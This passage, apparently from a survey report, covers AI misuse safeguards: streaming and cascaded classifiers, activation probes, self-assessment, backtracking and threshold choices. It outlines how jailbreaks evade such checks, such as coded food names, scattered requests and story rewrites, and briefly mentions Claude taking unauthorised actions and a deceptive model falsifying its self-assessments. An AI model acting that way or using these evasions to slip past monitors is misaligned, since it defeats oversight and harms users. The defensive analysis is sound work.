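| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

Qwen3Guard-Stream's delay more than doubled when its false positives were cut from 5% to 1%. ToRA may be faster partly because it stops after one high score, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two.

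The ranking also depends on the test. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe had the highest AUC at 98.6%, compared with 94.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8% for ToRA. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. One language model both marked the benchmark's onsets and annotated SingProbe's training data, which may have given SingProbe an advantage.

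## Staged checks and probes of the model's activations

The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system could stop an answer midway, but it did not take the prompt as input, and it ran on every token of every answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave the classifier the prompt along with the response, which made it harder to evade but increased the compute it needed. They then reduced the compute by putting a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one no longer ran on every token of every answer. They later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

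### Reading the response with its prompt

Some responses are recognizably harmful only when read with their prompts. If an attacker tells the model to replace the names of dangerous substances with the names of foods, the response reads like a recipe, and a classifier that checks only the response has no basis for blocking it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up such codes. Attackers got around it by scattering a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and having the model reassemble it.

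An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. It then reads the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, together with the prompt. The classifier can recognise the food names as a code because it also sees the instruction that defined them. A scattered request also tends to become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it.

Cunningham and colleagues' input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, needed no special training to work well when they gave it the response too. It replaced both old classifiers but used about 50% more computation than the pair, because the old output classifier was a smaller model. It would have used even more without caching, which lets the system reuse its earlier computation on the prompt.

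### A cheap check before a costly one

In a cascade, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the small classifier leads only to another check, so the developer can set its threshold very low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to send about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. At that threshold, even a fairly weak model can catch most attacks.

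Their small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. If running the large classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from making the first check cheaper.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Only part of this reduction came from the cascade, since the newer large classifier alone used three times less computation.

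A cascade also has a weakness that other layered defences do not. An attack only has to get past one of the two classifiers, rather than both, because an exchange that the small classifier passes never reaches the large one. If the small classifier catches 98% of attacks and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%, which is less than the large classifier might catch alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore chose a threshold at which the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from their earlier red-teaming, though this offers less protection against new kinds of attack.

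### Replacing the small classifier with a probe

A linear probe computes one number per token:

z = w · a + b

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of the main model's activations at that token, w has one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, not the main model. The activations depend on all the text the model has processed so far, so the probe scores the response in the context of its prompt, as an exchange classifier does.

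Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe of the model's activations. The probe can therefore use every layer without adding much compute. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of some 7,000 red-teaming exchanges succeeded, and the rate was higher with fewer layers.

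A single token can produce a stray high score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average z of the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a z of −3 and one has a z of 6. The one high token would give a probability of 99.8% by itself, but the average of −2.4 gives 8%. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If z jumps from −3 to 6 when harmful text begins and stays there, the average rises above zero only at the sixth harmful token. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

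### Training on openings that are still harmless

Like Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, the probe scores every token but learns from one label per exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss compares the score for those words with a harmless label in one exchange and a harmful label in the other.

If the probe gives the opening a 5% probability of harm, which is reasonable for harmless text, the loss is 3.00 in the harmful exchange and 0.05 in the harmless one, averaging 1.52. If it gives 50%, the loss is 0.69 in both. Training therefore pushes the score for a harmless opening towards 50%.

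Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe considers most harmful. If m is the averaged z at a token, the weight of that token's loss is

weight = e^m / (sum of e^m over all tokens in the exchange)

The table applies this to two invented exchanges, each with two scored positions. In both, m is −3 at the first position and 3 at the second.

| Exchange | Loss at the opening | Loss later | Ordinary average | Weighted loss |
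|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns harmful after the opening | 3.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless throughout | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 | 3.04 |

The probe correctly flagged the exchange that turned harmful but raised a false alarm in the other. The ordinary average penalises these two results equally. The weighted loss gives almost no weight to the low score on the harmful exchange's innocent opening and penalises the false alarm heavily, which suits a system where one high score can stop an answer.

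The averaging and the weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most. This loss also worked better for the probe than the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used for full classifiers.

The finished probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier and nearly as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues trained it partly on a larger classifier's scores, which they used as labels.

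### The combined system and its cost

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final z = 0.55 × z from the probe + 0.45 × z from the classifier

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the small text classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. However, the red-teamers attacked the whole system, so their results do not show how well the probe would withstand attacks alone.

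Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 second checks and 50 flags, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on did not end in a refusal.

If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, running it on 5.5% takes 0.055 units, and the probe adds almost nothing. The earlier cascade took 0.43 units, so the new system uses about an eighth as much computation, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

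The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
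| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic describes its refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. The drop is about 32% when measured against the newer version of that design in the table.

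### How far the attack tests support the ranking

The vulnerability counts are small, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k vulnerabilities) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where μ is the number expected. For the final system, k is 1. Even if μ were 5.57, there would still be a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none, so 5.57 is the upper end of a 95% interval. Divided by 198,000 queries, that is 28 per million. The same calculation for each system gives these intervals.

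| System | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system has the lowest rate of the four, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust, but its interval contains the rates of all the others. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 15% of the time.

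There is better evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the separate classifiers would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. The counts provide almost no evidence about which of the three newer systems is best.

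Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one person's queries are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, showing participants sample questions with their marking lists, and raising the top reward to $35,000. Better information and higher pay should have helped the attackers, which counts in favour of the newer systems, but the new questions may have been harder. The systems also guarded different Claude models.

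The times needed to find vulnerabilities are similarly mixed. Testers took 100 hours to find the one jailbreak that got all eight questions answered against the exchange classifier, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four that did so against the separate classifiers. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours to find on average. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not get all eight questions answered.

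According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools, although no participant in the programme did. The final system's bounty results also include no universal jailbreak, but it faced only about a third as many bounty queries as the cascade. These results are therefore weak evidence that such experts could not find one.

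### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first classifier described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) only determined whether a conversation was about biology. Anthropic's first check instead looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

Recognising biology is easier than recognising a harmful request, and the topic filter does not have to recognise jailbreaks. But it sends biology students' homework as well as attacks to the check that uses more compute, so the compute needed depends on how often users ask about the subject. A disguise that hides the topic could also defeat the filter. In the invented food example, a filter that reads only the response might classify it as cooking.

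For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI uses some topic classifiers that read activations and others that read text. They cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. If any classifier flags a conversation, it goes to a second check that takes more compute. This rule catches more harmful conversations than requiring the classifiers to agree would, but it also sends more harmless ones to the second check. That check is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It assigns the response to a category in a threat taxonomy, if one applies, and blocks the response if the category is high-risk.

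For higher-risk uses, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's method of pausing an answer for a further check. A false alarm then causes a short wait instead of a refusal. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the activation classifiers for each one. A developer can use a text classifier with a new model without retraining it, but should still test it there.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sorted requests into ones to refuse and ones to allow, then used them to test a version of Astra with safeguards.

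| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of the harmful requests, but its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 1.0% to 4.7%. The results also depend heavily on who chooses the prompts. In OpenAI's own biology tests, 99.8% of Astra's answers to the most severe prompts were safe without any monitor. SecureBio counts a request as refused if the system blocks it or the answer does not address it in substance. In its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that get through vary greatly in risk.

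### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google (2026) also lists safety filters outside its models and conditional system instructions among its protections. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names cybersecurity as one of four areas where severe risks are most likely to arise. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe research that led Google to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. They tested probes only on prompts, so the results do not show how well a probe would catch a response that turns harmful midway.

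The probes' main problem was long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. If each token in a 900,000-token prompt scores −2, and an attacker replaces 500 of them with a harmful request whose tokens each score 6, the average rises only to −1.996. In Google's tests, such a probe missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

Taking the highest running average instead fixes this but creates hundreds of thousands of chances for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the most informative tokens, and uses the highest window average as its score. A small neural network processes the activations before the averaging. The table compares this probe with the simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same texts.

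| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 14.2% |
| Windowed probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% |

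The windowed probe was trained only on short prompts. Training an older design directly on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times as much compute. These findings do not apply directly to Anthropic's probe, which uses a different loss and also processes responses. But Cunningham and colleagues truncated the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so those tests do not show how well the probe handles very long exchanges.

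Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to Gemini. Anthropic's system always runs its classifier before blocking. Google's design skips that second check for high-scoring prompts, so if the probe scores a harmless prompt above the upper threshold, the system flags it and the error affects the user.

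The combination had its lowest error when it consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of prompts. It could also match Flash's accuracy at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a system can have a low error and still miss many attacks. The uncertainty ranges of most combinations overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the cost saving than for the accuracy gain.

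The most worrying results are in the last column of the table, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack once as part of a story. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of these rewritten attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading only the text, missed about half as many. This weakens Anthropic's argument that activations are hard to manipulate, at least for probes that judge only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that such a reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve.

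## Having the model check its own answer

Classifiers and probes need separate weights that a developer has to train. A developer can instead have the main model judge the answer it has just written. Constitutional AI used this kind of self-critique to produce training data, but a model can also check its answers in live use. Researchers have both prompted and trained models to do this. In 2026 Anthropic added a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying.

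### Prompting the model to judge a finished answer

The simplest version needs no training. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) pasted an answer into a new prompt and asked a model whether the answer contained harmful content. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, then had each model check its own answers and the other's.

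| Checker | Answers written by | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

In these tests, the question came after the text. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers as harmful, including one about how to open a spreadsheet.

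Phute and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that the check reduced attack success to "virtually 0". Catching 49 of 50 answers is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 89%. The researchers had also hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicit, and no attacker was trying to fool the checker. Llama 2's false alarms would also have made it a poor filter for GPT-3.5.

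Later work has found prompting less dependable. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, reports that prompting alone was not enough to protect open models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post, says frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may recognise misuse when asked about it and still go along with it. But the post suggests that simple additions, such as a separate prompt asking about misuse, could help some of these models.

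### Training the model to label its answers

*SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to end every answer with a tag, "harmful" or "harmless". A few lines of ordinary code then remove the "harmless" tag and show the answer, or replace an answer tagged "harmful" with a fixed message. A missing tag triggers a warning.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to tell harmful text from harmless text, using examples from toxicity datasets. Each example comes with a conclusion and a reason written by a language model. In the second, the model learns to tag its answers by training on questions and answers that end with the right tag. These examples also include an instruction that the model is given in live use.

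Refusal training changes p(answer | question), so the model has to recognise the danger from the question. Self-Guard relies on

p(tag | question, answer)

and the answer often makes the harm obvious even when a jailbreak has disguised the question.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna, an open chat model with little safety training. The first two rows of the table average the results over nine well-known jailbreaks and the same questions asked without a jailbreak. The last two rows use 666 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet.

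| Model and test | No defence | Prompted to be harmless | Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.1, known jailbreaks | 61.10% | 44.00% | 5.20% |
| Vicuna 1.5, known jailbreaks | 57.80% | 41.85% | 7.15% |
| Vicuna 1.1, internet jailbreaks | 56.13% | 53.03% | 38.15% |
| Vicuna 1.5, internet jailbreaks | 44.71% | 44.06% | 28.90% |

Self-Guard did worse on the internet test mainly because the test counted answers that OpenAI's policy prohibited but that were not necessarily harmful, such as financial advice. On illegal activity, Self-Guard cut the attack success rate for Vicuna 1.1 from 45% to 8%. On financial advice, the rate rose from 52% to 87% because the model had learned to answer in detail but not to classify such advice as harmful. Adding examples of each prohibited subject to the first stage of training brought the overall rates below 10%.

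Both stages were necessary. Removing the first stage raised the success rate of the known jailbreaks against Vicuna 1.5 from 7.15% to 18.85%. Without the second, the models never added a tag, despite being instructed to. Scores on general ability tests changed by at most one percentage point, and Llama 2 Chat became less likely to refuse harmless questions.

### Training the model to start again

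Self-Guard checks an answer only once it is complete. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to interrupt an answer that has started badly, write a special reset token, and begin a new one. The system discards everything before the token.

Their training data contained a safe and an unsafe answer to each harmful prompt. To find a suitable place for the reset, they cut the unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2 judged the fragment unsafe. Training then had two stages:

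1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the prompt and the unsafe fragment, and learns to continue with a reset and the safe answer. The loss skips the fragment itself, so the model does not learn to write it.
2. In preference training with DPO, the model learns to prefer an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. Other pairs teach it not to abandon a safe answer for an unsafe one.

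The first stage, fine-tuning, achieved little by itself. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B used the reset 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning and 49.9% of the time after DPO. It gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without backtracking. For Gemma 2 2B, backtracking lowered the rate from 10.8% to 6.1%. Helpfulness scores rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

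If the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of these prompts, a reset rate of 50% must include many false alarms. A false alarm does less harm here than with a blocking classifier, because the user still gets an answer. On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

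With backtracking, as with a late classifier flag, the user may already have read the text that the system removes. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more precise version, in which the model specifies the type of violation and how far to go back, instead of discarding the whole answer.

### Reasoning models that notice the risk and comply

A reasoning model can check itself before it answers, but it may not act on what it finds. Yong and Bach's models could label harmful requests correctly while complying with them. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the awareness-compliance gap in *Self-Guard*. Their method has the same name as Wang and colleagues' but works differently and needs no training.

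They first add a reminder to the prompt that the model should be responsible. They then measure how this reminder changes the model's activations, averaged over about 1,000 harmful prompts, and strengthen the change while the model runs:

new activations = activations with the reminder + λ × average change

The number λ sets the strength. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3 4B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

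| Test | No defence | Reminder only | Reminder and stronger activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (plain harmful requests) | 40.8% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| PAIR (automated jailbreaks) | 53.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 44.3% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| FORTRESS | 52.0% | 24.4% | 17.4% |

The reminder alone accounted for most of the improvement. Changing the activations as well helped further but made the model somewhat worse at separating harmful from harmless requests on XSTest, where its F1 score fell from 92.5% to 89.3%.

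Zheng and colleagues measured awareness by searching the model's reasoning for words such as "harmful" and "illegal". This is a rough measure, since a model that wrote "this isn't illegal" would count as aware of the risk. But the phone-agent study found a similar gap, as its agents' awareness of danger was suppressed during tasks. All three defences the study tested worked by restoring that awareness, and a separate detector offered the best balance of cost and performance.

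### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

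The check takes little extra computation because the system has cached Claude's processing of the conversation, so Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning, often along with a long policy. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the output at about ten tokens and the added computation at under 2%.

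According to the same report, training again had two stages. First, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. As with backtracking, the loss covered only the part Claude was supposed to learn, which here was the assessment. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, for correctly identifying violations, their categories and refusals, and for giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

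On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out any harm that both models miss.

How well a model checks its own answers depends heavily on its ability. In a test of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Claude could also recognise harms that its assessment training had not covered. It still caught at least 80% of financial fraud cases after Anthropic removed all examples of such fraud from the training data. A probe trained on fixed categories has no comparable way to handle a new category.

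Self-assessment happens after the user has received the reply, so it does not block anything, and the assessment is not included in the later conversation. A 1% false positive rate would be high for a blocking system, but it is easier to tolerate when the flags only help decide which accounts to review. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. In one case, the check found more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single business customer.

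### Whether a jailbreak also fools the check

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a small moderation model may understand less, but the jailbreak has not already made it comply. Self-assessment uses the same weights to check the answer, with the jailbreak still in context, and assumes that reflecting on the conversation will counteract the jailbreak.

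*LLM Self Defense* offers little evidence on whether a model is worse at checking its own answers than another model's. Each model caught one more of the other's 50 harmful answers than of its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checker also saw only the answer, without the jailbreak.

Self-Guard is a better test because the model writes its tag with the jailbreak still in its context. Known jailbreaks that got Vicuna to answer usually did not get it to tag the answer as harmless. But these jailbreaks were designed to obtain an answer, and an attacker who knew about the tag could target it too. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the tags with secret code words. The method worked about as well with code words, though this does not show that they would stop a determined attacker. They also accept that there could always be a prompt that produces a harmful answer with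 a "harmless" tag.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested backtracking against an attack aimed at the check, giving the attacker full access to the model's weights. The table compares backtracking models with versions trained on the same data but without backtracking.

| Attack | Gemma: success without | Success with | Resets | Llama: success without | Success with | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
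| Forced harmful opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Automatically rewritten jailbreaks | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Optimised string of text | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Optimised string that also suppresses resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

Both models nearly always reset when the attacker forced a harmful opening without changing the prompt, but they reset less often when the prompt contained a jailbreak. Gemma did worst against the rewritten jailbreaks, where 60% of final answers were unsafe and only 23.5% of attempts led to a reset. Even if every reset had replaced an unsafe beginning with a safe answer, Gemma would have corrected only 28% of its unsafe answers (23.5 / (23.5 + 60)). This supports O'Shei's objection, although backtracking still reduced the success rate of every attack.

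Llama had a different problem with the same jailbreaks. It reset in 84.5% of attempts, yet 37% of its final answers were unsafe. These figures add up to 121.5%, so in at least 21.5% of attempts Llama reset and then wrote something unsafe anyway. The jailbreak was still in the prompt when it started again. If the system had shown a fixed refusal after every reset, at most 15.5% of the attacks could have succeeded.

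Anthropic's own figures support this. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who is blocked learns which messages trigger the check and can keep rewording them until one gets through. Running the check silently after the reply removes that feedback, which is a good reason to use the check for monitoring, but it does not make the model harder to fool.

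A developer can restore some independence by running the check in a new conversation that contains only the answer, as in the layered defence described at the start. But the model then has to process the answer again, and it can't use the prompt to interpret a coded reply. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-checks and separate controls. That seems sensible, because a separate classifier can fail on different conversations than a self-check does, and Anthropic says self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

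Separate controls matter more when the model itself may be misbehaving. Self-assessment has identified some cases where Claude took actions that users had not authorised. But a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also give false assessments, and training it to match a stronger teacher would not reveal this if the teacher had the same blind spot.

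## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

Classifiers, probes and self-checks all produce a score. The developer has to decide how high the score must be to raise a flag and what the system should do when that happens. Harmful exchanges are so rare that most of the people these decisions affect have done nothing wrong.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a system handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of them. The number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate. The two lower rates in the table match figures that Anthropic reported for different versions of its Constitutional Classifiers.

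| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

Better recall would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise that share only to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 28%. If only 10 of the million exchanges were harmful, the share would fall to about 2% at the original false positive rate.

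A developer may still be right to act on flags that are mostly wrong. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful one, and W the cost of acting against a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

which means when p is above W / (W + M). If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a wrongful refusal, the system should refuse whenever p is above about 0.1%. If it can do something that costs the user only a fifth as much as a refusal, the threshold falls to 0.02%. A milder response therefore lets a developer flag more.

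The formula is hard to apply directly. Nobody knows how much harm a missed request for help with a biological weapon would cause, and a classifier's scores are not true probabilities on live traffic, because harmful examples were far more common in its training data. Developers usually set a limit on false positives instead.

### Choosing a threshold on harmless traffic

To limit the false positive rate to 0.05%, a developer can score 100,000 harmless exchanges and set the threshold so that only the 50 highest-scoring exceed it. The developer then measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of attacks. If recall is too low, the developer can either improve the classifier or accept more false positives.

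The harmless sample has to be large. A classifier with an actual false positive rate of 0.05% would flag an average of 2.5 exchanges in a sample of 5,000, and about 8% of the time it would flag none.

Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". The margin limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a prompt that barely gets past the classifier usually elicits something in the margin rather than the dangerous content beyond it. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

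### Who receives the wrong flags

An average false positive rate hides large differences between users. In an invented example, chemists and biologists write 1% of the million exchanges but receive 400 of the 500 wrong flags. Their false positive rate is 4%, compared with 0.01% for everyone else. If the flags are independent, a chemist who has 50 exchanges a week has an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag, while the chance for other users with as many exchanges is 0.5%.

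Fable 5's safeguards also triggered unevenly across topics. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average but covered most requests related to biology and chemistry. A session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 20 independent exchanges, a 5% rate per session would mean flags on about 0.26% of exchanges.

A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called the 5% a false positive rate, but some of those flags were correct. In their own tests, the practitioner saw significantly more flags on legitimate security prompts, often triggered by routine terms such as "impact analysis". *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw flags on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index of economically useful work.

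### What the system can do with a flag

| Action | What a wrong flag costs the user | What an attacker still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the text midway | The rest of the answer | The text already shown |
| Refuse | The whole answer | A sign that this wording failed |
| Give a safer answer | Some useful detail | General information |
| Switch to a weaker model | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model will provide |
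| Send to human review | Some privacy, and possibly the account | The full answer, if review comes later |
| Require verified access | Time and personal documents | Full access, if the attacker passes the checks |

Refusals do more damage when a model is doing one step of a longer automated task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step of a protein-design workflow ends the whole workflow. It cites an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task. The safer, less detailed answers that safe-completion training encourages may keep the workflow going if the next step doesn't need the missing detail.

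Users usually lose less from being switched to a weaker model than from being refused, so the formula above gives a lower threshold for switching. Switching protects against misuse only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or reliably withholds it.

Staff time limits human review. Checking the flags in the first table at ten minutes each would take about 99 hours at a false positive rate of 0.05% and 649 hours at 0.38%, and would find the same 95 harmful exchanges either way. Developers can reduce the work by reviewing only accounts with repeated flags, such as at least three in 100 exchanges. Under that rule, an innocent user has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of review at a false positive rate of 0.05%. For the chemists in the example, whose false positive rate is 4%, the chance is 77%, so the rule could send most innocent chemists to review even if it rarely selects innocent users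 on average.

Later review also requires the developer to keep conversations. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all Fable 5 traffic, including business customers' traffic, and said it would log each time a person viewed the data. After customers complained, it announced in September that companies will be able to keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves (*Made with Fable 5.1*). A company's own staff can more easily tell whether a flagged task was part of someone's job, but this arrangement offers less protection if the company itself is misusing the model.

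### Fable 5's visible fallback

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user. The apps did the same with suspected distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one.

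By contrast, the API that developers used to connect their software to Fable 5 blocked a flagged request by default and gave a reason, according to Anthropic's system card. Developers could choose to have Opus answer instead.

According to the card, Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision later. With the fallback, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, so the fallback did withhold its extra ability there.

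### Safeguards that users could not see

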